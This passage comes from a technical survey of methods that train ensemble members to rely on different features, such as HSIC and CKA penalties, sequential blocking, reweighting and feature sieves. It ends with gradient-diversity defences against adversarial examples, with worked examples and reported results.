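$$\min_f \Big\{ \mathcal{L}(f) + \lambda \max_g \big( \mathrm{HSIC}(f, g) - \lambda_g \mathcal{L}(g) \big) \Big\}.$$

The inner part trains $g$ to predict the label and to depend as strongly as possible on $f$. The outer part trains $f$ to predict the label while reducing that dependence. $g$ keeps training throughout because a fixed $g$ would represent only one way of using texture. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the published code updates each network once per mini-batch.

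Bahng and colleagues trained ReBias on MNIST digits whose background colour usually corresponded to the digit, then tested it on digits with random background colours. The biased network used 1 × 1 convolutions, which can detect colour but not shape. The table includes RUBi, an earlier method that uses a biased model's predictions to reweight the main model's.

| Training digits with the usual colour | Ordinary training | RUBi | ReBias |
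|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 13.7% | 22.7% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 43.0% | 64.2% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 90.4% | 76.0% |
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 93.6% | 88.1% |

ReBias helped most when exceptions were rare, although 22.7% accuracy is still poor for ten classes. During training, accuracy rose as HSIC fell. Because the experimenters controlled both features, this is good evidence that lower dependence on a colour model can mean greater use of shape. On a two-dimensional toy problem with no exceptions, test accuracy rose from 55% to 89%.

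The gains on photographs were smaller. On ImageNet-A, a set of images that standard classifiers often get wrong, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 29.6%. Accuracy averaged over combinations of texture and class rose from 88.8% to 90.5%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. *RC2020 Report* (2021), an independent reproduction, gives averages "in the converging cases", which suggests that training did not always converge.

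HSIC also accounts for correlations between inputs, which unweighted input gradients ignore. For linear models with normally distributed inputs, Bahng and colleagues prove that outputs are independent exactly when the weights are orthogonal after weighting by the data's covariance. This weighted measure correctly gave 1 for the two models reading two equal pixels, and their CKA is also 1. There is no such exact result for nonlinear networks, but they argue that the penalty pushes $f$ to separate images that $g$ treats as alike and to bring together images that $g$ separates.

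### Kernel width and batch size

With an RBF kernel, the width $\sigma$ can determine the result. If $\sigma$ is much smaller than the distances between activations, every image resembles only itself and both kernel matrices are close to the identity. CKA is then close to 1 for any two networks, and its gradient almost vanishes. If $\sigma$ is much larger than the distances, all entries are close to 1, and centring reduces HSIC to almost zero. Bahng and colleagues set the width to 1 for the digits and to the median distance between activations for photographs and videos. Smerkous and colleagues mostly use the linear kernel, which takes less compute and has no width to set.

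Small batches cause a related error. When both matrices equal the identity, the formula above gives $1/(N-1)$, which is 0.067 for a batch of 16 and 0.008 for a batch of 128. This can happen with the linear kernel too, if a layer has far more units than the batch has images. Bahng and colleagues therefore use an unbiased estimate, which sets the diagonals of both matrices to zero (written $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$) and corrects for the averages:

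$$\frac{1}{N(N-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf{1}\;\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf{1}}{(N-1)(N-2)} - \frac{2}{N-2}\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf{1}\right].$$

This estimate is right on average but noisy in a single batch. For networks A and B it gives −4/3 instead of 0. Bahng and colleagues used batches of 128 or 256 images.

### Why accurate members must share information

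ReBias measures dependence over all classes together, and by that measure the features of two accurate members cannot be independent. If half of the photographs show birds and each member's features determine the label, the two members' features share at least the one bit of information in the label. With 100 equally common classes, they share at least $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits.

In the example with four photographs, suppose A and B also respond to the class, which adds 2 to both units for the four birds. Suppose also that there are four photographs without birds, where the units follow the same pattern but with 2 subtracted. Over all eight photographs, each unit has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so their CKA is $(4/5)^2 = 0.64$, although it is still 0 within either class. Training can lower the 0.64 by weakening the members' response to the class, which reduces accuracy.

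Rame and Cord therefore penalize only the information that members share beyond the label. They call it conditional redundancy, and it equals the conditional mutual information $I(Z_1; Z_2 \mid Y)$, where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are two members' features and $Y$ is the label. Nobody can compute this directly for high-dimensional features, so they estimate it with an additional network, the discriminator:

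1. They pair the two members' features for the same image.
2. They form a second set of pairs, in which the two members' features come from different images of the same class.
3. The discriminator receives a pair and its class, and learns to output the probability $w$ that both halves came from one image.
4. The members train to lower the average of $\log\frac{w}{1-w}$ on the same-image pairs, along with their own classification losses.

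For a perfect discriminator, that average equals the conditional redundancy. If both members encode the exact shade of the sky, the shades match in same-image pairs and usually differ in the others. The discriminator can then tell the two kinds of pair apart, and the penalty pushes at least one member to stop encoding the shade.

The full loss for $M$ members is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{CEB}_i + \frac{\delta}{M-1}\sum_{i<j} R_{ij},$$

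where $R_{ij}$ is the estimate for members $i$ and $j$. The first term, the conditional entropy bottleneck, is a classification loss with an extra part that pulls each image's features towards the average for its class. Without this part, training was unstable. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 for four ResNet-32 members that shared their early layers:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independent | 76.7% |
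| Bottleneck only | 77.0% |
| Bottleneck and redundancy, ignoring the label | 77.3% |
| Bottleneck and conditional redundancy | 77.5% |

Conditioning on the label added only 0.2 points, about as much as results varied between runs. With four entirely separate networks, the full method reached 77.9%, against 77.4% for independent training. Five networks trained this way matched seven independent ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.0%. The test images are ordinary ones without a known shortcut, so a gain could come from less correlated errors of any kind.

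Conditioning on the class can also make the penalty ineffective against some shared features. Suppose every bird in the training set has the same blue sky behind it. Two identical members that detect only the sky then give the same constant output for every bird. A constant carries no information, so the conditional redundancy is zero even though the members are identical. The penalty can discourage both members from relying on the sky only if the sky varies within the class and the members encode that variation. The bottleneck may make them less likely to encode it, because it draws the features of each class together.

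### Dividing out a known classifier

Xu and colleagues, who proved that a gradient penalty can favour reusing old features, remove a known classifier's information at the level of predicted probabilities. Let $w_1(x)_i$ be the probability that the known classifier gives class $i$, and $w_x(x)_i$ the probability from a full classifier trained on everything in the image. The orthogonal classifier is

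$$w_2(x)_i = \frac{p(i)\,w_x(x)_i / w_1(x)_i}{\sum_j p(j)\,w_x(x)_j / w_1(x)_j},$$

where $p(i)$ is the frequency of class $i$. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If sky and shape are independent within each class, the evidence from the whole image is the product of the evidence from each, so dividing out the sky leaves the shape.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and for a bird against blue sky, the sky classifier gives a probability of 0.9 and the full classifier gives 0.99. The odds are 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. Dividing the full classifier's odds by the sky classifier's gives 11 to 1, or a probability of about 0.92. For the same bird on a lawn, the sky classifier gives 0.1 and the full classifier gives 0.55, so the ratio is again 11 to 1. The orthogonal classifier gives the same answer for both photographs, as a shape classifier should.

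The construction assumes that every class is possible for every input, that the full classifier uses all the features, and that both classifiers give correct probabilities. Modern networks often violate the last assumption. If the sky classifier outputs 0.999 where 0.99 would be right, the odds for the shape change by a factor of about ten.

Xu and colleagues also considered training a new classifier on reweighted examples, each with weight $p(y)/w_1(x)_y$. If the sky classifier gives a bird image a 0.01 probability of being a bird, that image gets a weight of 50. They found this less stable because a few such examples can dominate a batch.

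### Kernel alignment in ensembles

When no biased or known model is available, developers can penalize the average CKA over all pairs of members and over several layers. Smerkous and colleagues found that this penalty hardly pushes two nearly identical members apart. If $\phi$ is the angle between two members' centred matrices, CKA is $\cos\phi$, and its slope, $-\sin\phi$, is close to zero when the angle is small. They replace the cosine with $\phi^{-s}$, an energy like that between electric charges. At an angle of 0.1 radians, where CKA is 0.995, the slope of $\cos\phi$ has magnitude 0.1 and that of $\phi^{-2}$ has magnitude 2,000. They report that the resulting ensembles kept their accuracy and were better at recognizing unfamiliar images. Members can disagree about unfamiliar images for many reasons, so this result does not show which features they used.

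In *Exploring new ways*, Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) trained one ResNet-34 normally on CIFAR-10, then trained a second with a penalty on activations at a chosen layer that a linear map could predict from the first network's. They measured shared errors with Cohen's kappa, which is 0% if two networks' errors overlap only as much as their accuracies imply and 100% if the networks always fail together. Kappa was 52% for random restarts. The penalty lowered it to between 44% and 46%, depending on the layer, and raised the pair's accuracy from 95.4% to between 95.5% and 95.7%. A penalty on linear CKA with the same weight lowered kappa less, to between 47% and 50%.

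The drop in shared errors is small given how much the representations changed. The two networks' representations became almost completely dissimilar in the middle layers, but became more alike again after the next layer that reduced the image's resolution. Wald and colleagues do not say which features the second network learned.

A low CKA can also arise while two members rely on exactly the same feature. Suppose each has a unit for the sky with a variance of 1, plus a private unit with variance $V$ that responds to some irrelevant detail, and the next layer ignores the private unit. If the three quantities are uncorrelated, the linear CKA is

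$$\frac{1}{1 + V^2}.$$

With $V = 10$ this is about 0.01, even though both members make the same predictions from the sky. The private units have the same effect as the unused corner pixels that let members satisfy the gradient penalty.

### From weights to representations

On MNIST-CIFAR, Yunis decomposed each trained network's weight matrices into ranked directions and barred later networks from using the top three on the input side. To see what each network relied on, Yunis swapped either the digits or the photographs between classes while keeping the labels. Swapping the digits produced almost 100% errors at first, and swapping the photographs produced more than 70% errors in late rounds. The method failed when it treated each weight matrix as one long vector, probably because orthogonality is easy to reach in many dimensions.

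It also failed to help larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18s on ten ImageNet classes, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on their combined features to recognize the 100 classes of CIFAR-100:

| Features from | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Random restarts | 29.8% |
| Blocked weight directions | 30.4% |
| CKA penalty | 35.7% |

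Networks with blocked directions had about the same CKA with one another as random restarts did. Yunis concludes that they had probably found the same features again with the units in a different order. The CKA penalty in the last row addresses this by penalizing the new network's CKA, averaged over several layers, with one earlier network chosen at random for each batch. The gain of 5.9 points is good evidence that the combined features contained more useful information. The test had no planted shortcut, so it does not show that any member gave up a simple feature for a complex one.

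Anyone who reimplements the penalty should check the formula. If $X$ and $Y$ hold centred activations with one row per image, linear CKA is

$$\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

The thesis prints $XY^{\top}$ instead of $X^{\top}Y$ and makes the same change in the denominator. With images in rows, that version depends on the order of the units, which CKA is not supposed to do.

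The penalty did not help language models. Yunis trained small Transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Random restarts had a cross-entropy of 7.68, and five versions of the CKA penalty scored between 7.69 and 7.72. Yunis writes at the start of the chapter that diversity losses also help in language modelling, but the results there show only that ordinary ensembles beat a single larger model.

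To find out why, Yunis used CKA to compare the gradients of the members' prediction losses at each layer. In the image classifiers, the penalty lowered the CKA of both the representations and these gradients. In the language models, it lowered only the CKA of the representations, and the gradients remained as similar as those of random restarts. Yunis takes this as a sign that the members had rearranged their representations without changing what they computed. Methods that targeted the language models' outputs did no better. Negative correlation learning and giving extra weight to tokens that earlier members had predicted badly or with high uncertainty gave cross-entropies between 7.65 and 7.69, not significantly different from those of random restarts.

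## Training models one after another

Instead of training all the members together, developers can train them in sequence by repeating four steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
2. Find out what it relied on, for example from its input gradients or its weights.
3. Block that, either with a penalty, by removing it from the data, or by changing how much each example counts.
4. Train the next model and return to step 2. Stop when accuracy falls too far.

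Simplicity bias should help when models are trained one after another. If ordinary training tends to find the simplest feature, blocking that feature should make the next model learn the next simplest. The methods differ mainly in what they block, and most of their failures come from blocking too little or too much.

### Find another explanation

In 2017, Ross and colleagues described a sequential method called find-another-explanation. It uses the right-reasons penalty on gradients at marked inputs, but takes the marks from earlier models instead of from a person. If $A_k$ is the mask used to train model $k$, then

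$$A_0 = 0, \qquad A_{k+1} = A_k \cup M_c[\nabla_x f_k].$$

As before, $M_c$ marks the gradient entries that are at least $c$ times the largest one. Because of the union, the mask can only grow.

Suppose a photograph has four pixels. The first two show sky, the third lies on the bird's outline and the fourth is uninformative. The first model's gradient entries have sizes 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With $c = 0.67$ the cutoff is 0.60, so the mask covers the two sky pixels. The second model is penalized on those pixels, and its gradient entries have sizes 0.05, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. The cutoff is now 0.54, which adds the outline pixel to the mask. A third model has only the uninformative pixel left, so its accuracy should collapse.

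Each training example has its own mask, so the method can track a feature whose position varies between images. Ross and colleagues stop training new models when accuracy falls, when the gradients no longer change, or when the gradients change only after a large increase in the penalty's weight. An expert then inspects the models and picks one. The number of models also gives a rough idea of how redundant the data are.

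On the toy colour images, the first model used the corner rule, the second used the top-row rule, and the third did no better than guessing. The penalty weight was 1,000 for the second model and 1,000,000 for the third, and Ross and colleagues warn that such a strong penalty can make the low accuracy misleading. On Decoy MNIST, one round of masking restored the accuracy that the same network reaches on digits without grey squares, although nobody had marked the squares.

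In the last rounds on Decoy MNIST, however, some models went back to using the squares, probably because the mask had by then grown to cover much of the digit too. The penalty is soft, so once it covers both features, it no longer favours one over the other.

On Iris-Cancer, the first model relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later models had smaller input gradients for those measurements, lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy. A developer who stopped at the first drop in training accuracy would have missed the better models.

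The method did less well on text. Ross and colleagues applied it to newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. The most influential words changed from round to round and mostly remained plausible. Training accuracy generally stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

Find-another-explanation fails when the first model already uses every input, as happened on the two-dimensional data. Ross and colleagues gave this failure as a reason for moving to local independence training.

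### Projecting out the directions a network used

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) block directions in input space, rather than whole inputs as a mask does. A direction can combine many inputs. Their method relies on the finding that one-hidden-layer networks often depend on very few directions.

Let $P$ be a projection onto $k$ directions, where $k$ is much smaller than the number of inputs, and let $P_\perp = I - P$ keep everything else. A network $f$ has what they call low-dimensional simplicity bias if, for any two examples $x$ and $x'$,

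$$f(Px + P_\perp x') \approx f(x),$$

and yet a new network trained only on $P_\perp x$ is also accurate. In other words, replacing everything outside the few chosen directions with another example's values hardly changes the output, even though the replaced part contains enough information to classify well.

Morwani and colleagues prove this for data in which the features are independent of one another within each class. One feature, $x_1$, separates the classes with a single cut and a margin $\gamma \ge 1$. No other feature does so, but at least one separates them with a more complicated boundary, as a slab feature does. If training converges, and some technical conditions hold, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and suitably scaled starting weights ends up with an output proportional to

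$$\max(0,\, 1 + \gamma x_1) - \max(0,\, 1 - \gamma x_1).$$

No other feature appears in the formula, however many there are. The theorem covers a much broader class of data than the earlier one by Shah and colleagues.

The training method, OrthoP, takes the leading principal components of the first network's input weights as $P$ and trains the second network on $P_\perp x$. On data that satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the first network uses only $x_1$ and the second uses only the other features.

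For real images, Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on 2,048 features from a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50. Imagenette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, and Waterbirds shows birds on land or water backgrounds. The last two columns give the fraction of errors that a second network did not share with the first, out of the total for whichever network made fewer errors.

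| Dataset | Directions in $P$ | Accuracy, first network | Accuracy, second network (OrthoP) | Errors not shared, independent training | Errors not shared, OrthoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.4% | 91.4% | 3.9% | 21.2% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.7% | 71.9% | 6.6% | 11.4% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 90.3% | 89.9% | 2.9% | 14.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 5.6% |

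The second networks are accurate and make more errors of their own, but they still share about 80% or more of their errors with the first. On MNIST-CIFAR, the correlation between the two networks' outputs within a class fell from 0.998 for independent training to 0.79. The digits and photographs are paired at random within a class, so a network that used only the digit and one that used only the photograph should have almost uncorrelated outputs. A correlation of 0.79 suggests that both networks still used much of the same evidence. Removing one direction out of 2,048 probably leaves plenty of information about the digit in the others.

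Morwani and colleagues also tested robustness by averaging the two networks' logits and adding Gaussian noise to the pretrained features. The ensemble with an OrthoP network was much more robust than one with an independently trained second network, though they plot this result without giving exact figures. Random noise does not reverse a shortcut, so the result is weak evidence of which features the networks used. Waterbirds, where the background is a known shortcut, could have been a better test, but the reported accuracy weights each combination of bird and background by its share of the training data, so birds on unusual backgrounds barely affect it.

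In networks with two or three hidden layers, the early weights became less concentrated in a few directions, so projecting only the input may miss more of what a deep network uses. Yunis instead constrains the weight matrices within the network, and later networks in that sequence began to use the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR.

### Changing how much each example counts

Another way to train models in sequence is to reweight the training examples while leaving the inputs unchanged. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) look for a weighting of the training data on which the existing features do badly, then train new features on the reweighted data. If the new features achieve a lower loss on that data, they must contain useful information that the old ones lacked.

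In practice, they train the first model normally and split the training data into the examples it gets right and those it gets wrong. The next model minimizes the loss on whichever group it does worse on:

$$\min_f \max_{D \in \mathcal{P}} \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell\big(f(x), y\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the collection of groups, and each round adds two more.

Their digit experiment shows why this works. The label matches the digit's shape in 75% of training examples and its colour in 80% or 90%, depending on which of two training sets the example comes from. The first model therefore uses colour. Colour gives the right answer for every example in one group and the wrong answer for every example in the other, so a second model that relied on it would have 0% accuracy on its worse group. Shape is right about 75% of the time in both groups, so the second model learns shape.

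After the last round, Zhang and colleagues distill the models into one new network. The network has a separate linear output for each earlier model, trained to reproduce that model's predictions. The shared layers therefore have to represent the features from every round.

The experiments used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting tumours. Training images come from three hospitals and test images from another. The models from three successive rounds scored 66.6%, 73.2% and 61.8% on the test hospital. A linear classifier on the frozen, combined features of the first two rounds reached 78.2%, better than either model alone. It also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points instead of 9.8. Adding the third round lowered accuracy to 72.9%. The third model's features were weaker, and the combined network had to fit more features into the same space.

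A classifier may not use the right feature even when it is available. In the digit experiment, the test set reverses the relation between colour and label. Ordinary training on the frozen combined features reached only 35.6% test accuracy, because colour was still the better predictor in training. Six methods designed for OOD data scored between 68.4% and 70.4% on the same features. Five of them compare the two training sets and can therefore detect that colour is less stable than shape. A network trained without any colour scored 72.1%. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings for these methods using test accuracy.

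Zhang and colleagues also warn against assuming that the second model in a sequence is the right one. Some methods are designed to learn the second-easiest feature, and one of them scored 70.9% on the coloured digits. When they changed the noise levels so that shape predicted the label better than colour did, the same method's score fell to 51.0%, although the task had become easier.

Reweighting needs examples on which the old features fail. If every training bird has a blue sky behind it and nothing else does, a first model that relies on the sky makes no errors, and the second group is empty. Zhang and colleagues argue that no further rounds are needed when the first model is already perfect in every training environment, but the sky model meets that condition too. When a shortcut is perfectly predictive, a developer has to block the feature itself.

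*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. The method briefly trains a small proxy model and records its loss on each example at several checkpoints. Examples whose loss falls steadily or ends low probably contain an easy feature. The large model then trains more often on the remaining examples, or on versions of them that another language model has rephrased. The method produces one model rather than a set, and it too depends on some examples lacking the easy feature.

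### Erasing features inside one network

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, run the cycle of finding and blocking within a single network. They attach a small auxiliary network to one of the middle layers and alternate between two steps:

- **Identify.** The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from that layer's activations. Its gradients do not reach the main network, so it can only use features that already exist there.
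- **Erase.** At regular intervals, the auxiliary network's weights stay fixed while the early layers of the main network train to make its predictions useless.

The erasing step uses a forgetting loss, the cross-entropy between the auxiliary prediction $\hat y$ and equal probabilities for all $n$ classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log \hat y_k .$$

With two classes, a confident prediction of 0.99 and 0.01 gives a loss of 2.31. The minimum, 0.69, occurs when both probabilities are 0.5. The early layers can reach this minimum by discarding the features the auxiliary network uses. A small auxiliary network near the input can detect only simple features, while a larger one, or one attached further up, detects more complex ones. Its size and position therefore determine which features the early layers discard.

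The sieve worked very well on digits whose colour and shape both determine the label. With colour randomized in the test images, accuracy was 99.5%, compared with 57.0% for ordinary training. The sieve helped much less on MNIST-CIFAR, where accuracy with the digit randomized rose only from 58.1% to 62.4%, although networks can learn to tell the cars from the trucks far better than that. With the photograph randomized instead, accuracy was 48.9%, so the sieve had stopped the network from using the digit.

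Tiwari and Shenoy chose the sieve's settings using validation images in which the unwanted feature was random. They can also steer the network towards the simple feature by randomizing the complex one instead. This flexibility is useful, but the developer has to indicate during training which feature the network should use. With an ensemble, the developer can leave that choice until selecting a member.

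In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, almost everyone with blond hair in the training set is a woman. With the sieve, accuracy at recognizing hair colour on the portraits that break this pattern rose from 52.5% to 88.0%. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 40.0%. Some of that gain may come from the starting weights, since the sieve began from a pretrained network. In the same comparison, self-supervised pretraining followed by ordinary training reached 34.2%.

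The sieve and the parallel gradient penalty have both been tested on a dataset of photographed activities, whose backgrounds match the activities in training but differ in the test set. With settings chosen using OOD images, the sieve scored 72.1% with a ResNet-18, and the best member of the gradient-penalty set scored 67.1% with a ResNet-50. Tiwari and Shenoy also report a comparison without OOD images, with 65.8% for the sieve and 64.4% for the gradient penalty. This comparison is less fair than it looks because the 64.4% is the members' average accuracy in an experiment where Teney and colleagues had used OOD images to choose the penalty's weight.

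*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) instead changes the network itself, using learned activation functions that shift its preference towards either the digit or the photograph in MNIST-CIFAR collages. Two members trained with different activation functions could then rely on different features without any blocking. But accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous data, and with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the simple feature.

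### Sequential or parallel training

Teney and colleagues started with sequential training and built the parallel version only as a baseline. To their surprise, the parallel version quickly did better, and despite much effort they could not get sequential training to match it. On the collages, each new model relied on another pixel of the handwritten digit and never on a different tile. This held even after they had trained a very large number of models, whether the penalty compared a new model with the previous one or with all earlier ones. They report that Ross's group told them privately that sequential training "doesn't work in most cases".

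This result is expected with a gradient penalty. The earlier models are fixed, so a new one only needs the easiest solution that avoids their gradients. Relying on an unused pixel of the digit satisfies the penalty with almost no loss of accuracy, while learning to recognize clothing is much harder. The theorem by Xu and colleagues, in which a gradient penalty favours reusing the sky, also applies directly because it assumes a fixed first model.

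Parallel training does not always avoid the problem, though. In the later collage experiments, eight members trained together with a squared-cosine penalty all still relied on the digit, each using a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues describe their sequential attempts without giving accuracies, so we can't tell how large the gap was.

What a method blocks seems to matter at least as much as whether the models are trained in sequence or in parallel. Find-another-explanation produced a model that did not rely on the grey squares in one round, and Yunis's sequence eventually produced one that used the photographs. Both methods block more than a single gradient direction at each image. A fair comparison of sequential and parallel training would use the same form of blocking and the same total computation for each. Until someone runs that comparison, parallel training is the better default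 for gradient penalties, but the evidence does not rule out sequential training that blocks features in other ways.

### How errors carry forward

Each later model depends on the method correctly identifying what the earlier models used. If the method blocks only part of a feature, the next model can use the rest. For example, if a shortcut occupies a square of 16 pixels and each round marks two of them, it could take eight full training runs to block the whole shortcut. A developer who stopped after four would then have four models that all rely on it.

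Blocking too much is worse, because once an input is added to the growing mask, it stays blocked for every later model. If the first model uses both the sky and the bird's outline, the mask covers both, and no later model can rely on shape alone. Gradients can also be large in uninformative regions, as they were on the empty blocks of BlockMNIST, so the mask may cover the wrong pixels.

Projection has the same weakness, and a small example shows how quickly the damage grows. Let $s$ describe the sky and $t$ the shape, both equal to 1 for training birds and −1 for other photographs. The first model computes $s\cos\theta + t\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 if it uses only the sky. After projection, the second model can use only

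$$-s\sin\theta + t\cos\theta,$$

which has size $\cos\theta - \sin\theta$ on the training data. At $\theta = 0$ this is 1, and the second model gets a clean shape feature. At 10 degrees it is 0.81, and at 30 degrees it is 0.37. At 45 degrees, where the first model uses both features equally, sky and shape cancel and nothing is left to learn. In parallel training, the first model could still give up its share of the shape.

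Reweighting carries errors forward in a different way. Mislabelled examples tend to be among those the first model gets wrong, so they count for more in the next round. Zhang and colleagues stop each round when they detect overfitting on validation data, which should limit the effect but can't remove the wrong labels.

### When a sequence is still preferable

The clearest case for training models one after another is when a model already exists and the developer cannot retrain it. Rich feature construction needs only the existing model's predictions on the training examples, so it would work even if the developer could query that model but not inspect it. Find-another-explanation also needs the existing model's input gradients, and OrthoP needs its first-layer weights.

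Limited memory is another reason to train models one after another, since only one network has to train at a time. But the masks also take up space. At one bit per input value, masks for 1.28 million colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels take about 24 gigabytes, which fits on a disk but not on most graphics cards. If several machines are available, training in sequence also takes longer than training in parallel, because each model cannot start until the previous one has finished.

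Training models one after another is convenient when the number of useful features in the data is unknown. Parallel training requires choosing the number of models in advance, and a wrong guess can mean retraining all of them. In a sequence, if the last model fails, the earlier ones are unaffected. A drop in accuracy can mean either that no useful features remain or that the next one is hard to learn, so when deciding whether to stop, it is safer to compare each new model's accuracy with chance than with the first model's.

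## Gradient diversity as a defence against adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that those made to fool one model also fool another trained separately. An attacker who cannot inspect a model can therefore create adversarial examples on a substitute, called a surrogate, and use them against the original. Transfer also weakens ensembles, because a change that fools most members changes their combined prediction.

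Several researchers have penalized aligned input gradients to reduce the transfer of adversarial examples between ensemble members. Their experiments also show how members with misaligned gradients respond to small, finite changes to an image, whereas the derivation of local independence covers only infinitesimal changes.

### Why misaligned loss gradients should reduce transfer

An attacker tries to raise a member's loss $J$, so the gradient that matters here is that of the loss. If two members' loss gradients are aligned, a small change that harms one harms the other. If they are orthogonal, the most harmful small change for one leaves the other's loss as it was, to first order. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, built this idea into a penalty called the gradient alignment loss:

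$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x J_a, \nabla_x J_b)\big).$$

This expression is a smooth approximation to the largest cosine, so the most similar pair of members counts most.

With two classes, a member's loss gradient is a multiple of its log-odds gradient, and the multiple has the same sign for every member because they share the label. The cosine is then the same as in local independence training. With more classes,

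$$\nabla J = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k\,(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y),$$

where $y$ is the correct class, $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. The loss gradient therefore also depends on which wrong class the member finds most plausible. Suppose two members have the same gradient for "bird", $(1, 0, 0)$. One gives all its remaining probability to "aeroplane", with gradient $(0, 1, 0)$, and the other to "frog", with gradient $(0, 0, 1)$. The cosine for the bird logits is 1, but the loss gradients lie along $(-1, 1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0, 1)$, and their cosine is 0.5. The members recognize birds in the same way and differ only in what they mistake them for.

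A larger difference is that Kariyappa and Qureshi penalize the cosine itself rather than its square, so two members do best when their gradients are exactly opposite. Any small change that raises one member's loss then lowers the other's, which is ideal for defending against an attacker. But members with opposite gradients can rely on the same feature, so local independence training gives them the maximum penalty.

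Kariyappa and Qureshi trained ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with adversarial examples made against a separate ensemble. When no pixel value changed by more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, the gradient penalty raised accuracy in the hardest of five tests from 8.6% to 50.0%. At 0.09, it raised accuracy only from 3.2% to 11.7%. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%. An existing defence, which trains the members on adversarial examples made against another network, reached 65.9% at 0.03 without the penalty and 71.3% with it.

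### How much harder it is to fool every member

Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Joint Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations*, calculated how much protection misaligned gradients can give. They use the gradient of each member's predicted-class score instead of its loss. Suppose there are $k$ members whose gradients all have length $l$, every pair has the same cosine $c$, and the attacker has to lower every member's score by at least $\delta$. Adding up the $k$ requirements shows that the change $r$ must be at least $k\delta$ divided by the length of the summed gradients. That length is $l\sqrt{k(1 + (k-1)c)}$, so

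$$\|r\| \;\ge\; \frac{\delta\sqrt{k}}{l\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\,c}} .$$

With three identical members, the smallest sufficient change has length $\delta/l$, the same as for one member. Orthogonal gradients make it 1.7 times as long, and a cosine of −0.4 between each pair of gradients makes it 3.9 times as long. At −0.5 the three gradients sum to zero, so to first order no change lowers all three scores.

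The lowest cosine that every pair among $k$ vectors can share is $-1/(k-1)$. The gradient alignment loss pulls every pair towards −1, which more than two members cannot all reach. Dabouei and colleagues blame this for the unstable training they saw with that loss. Their own penalty averages $(\cos + \frac{1}{k-1})^2$ over pairs. A second term makes the members' gradients equally long, because an attacker can often change the average prediction by fooling only the most sensitive member. Without that term, successful attacks fooled on average 58% of the members in ensembles of two, 37% in ensembles of three and 34% in ensembles of four, which is little more than one member in each case.

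The smallest change that fooled a four-member CIFAR-10 ensemble trained with both terms was about 2.5 times as large as the smallest change that fooled its most robust member. Dabouei and colleagues write that the members learn to rely on distinct sets of features. Their evidence is pictures of the members' gradients, but the BlockMNIST experiments showed that gradients can be large on uninformative parts of an image.

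### Why the models must also be smooth

All of this reasoning is first-order, but an attacker takes a step of finite size, and over that distance a curved loss can change in ways the gradient at the starting point does not predict. Take the losses

$$J_F = x_1, \qquad J_G = x_2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}x_1^2 .$$

At the origin, the gradients of $J_F$ and $J_G$ are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so their squared cosine is zero. A step of 0.5 along $x_1$ raises $J_F$ by 0.5 and $J_G$ by $\beta/8$. If $\beta = 8$, the step an attacker would choose against $F$ raises $J_G$ twice as much as $J_F$.

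Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved a bound that includes this effect. They consider an attacker who wants both models to output a particular wrong class. Transfer happens when both models classify the original image correctly and both give the attacker's class for the altered one. If the attack always succeeds on the first model, the probability of transfer is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1 + \bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2},$$

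provided that the denominator is positive. The quantities are:

- $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$, the models' average losses on ordinary data;
- $\ell_{\min}$, the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's class on an unaltered input;
- $\epsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make;
- $B$, an upper limit on the length of the loss gradients;
- $\bar S$, the highest cosine between the two loss gradients at any input;
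- $\beta$, an upper limit on how fast the loss gradients change as the input moves, which is small for smooth models.

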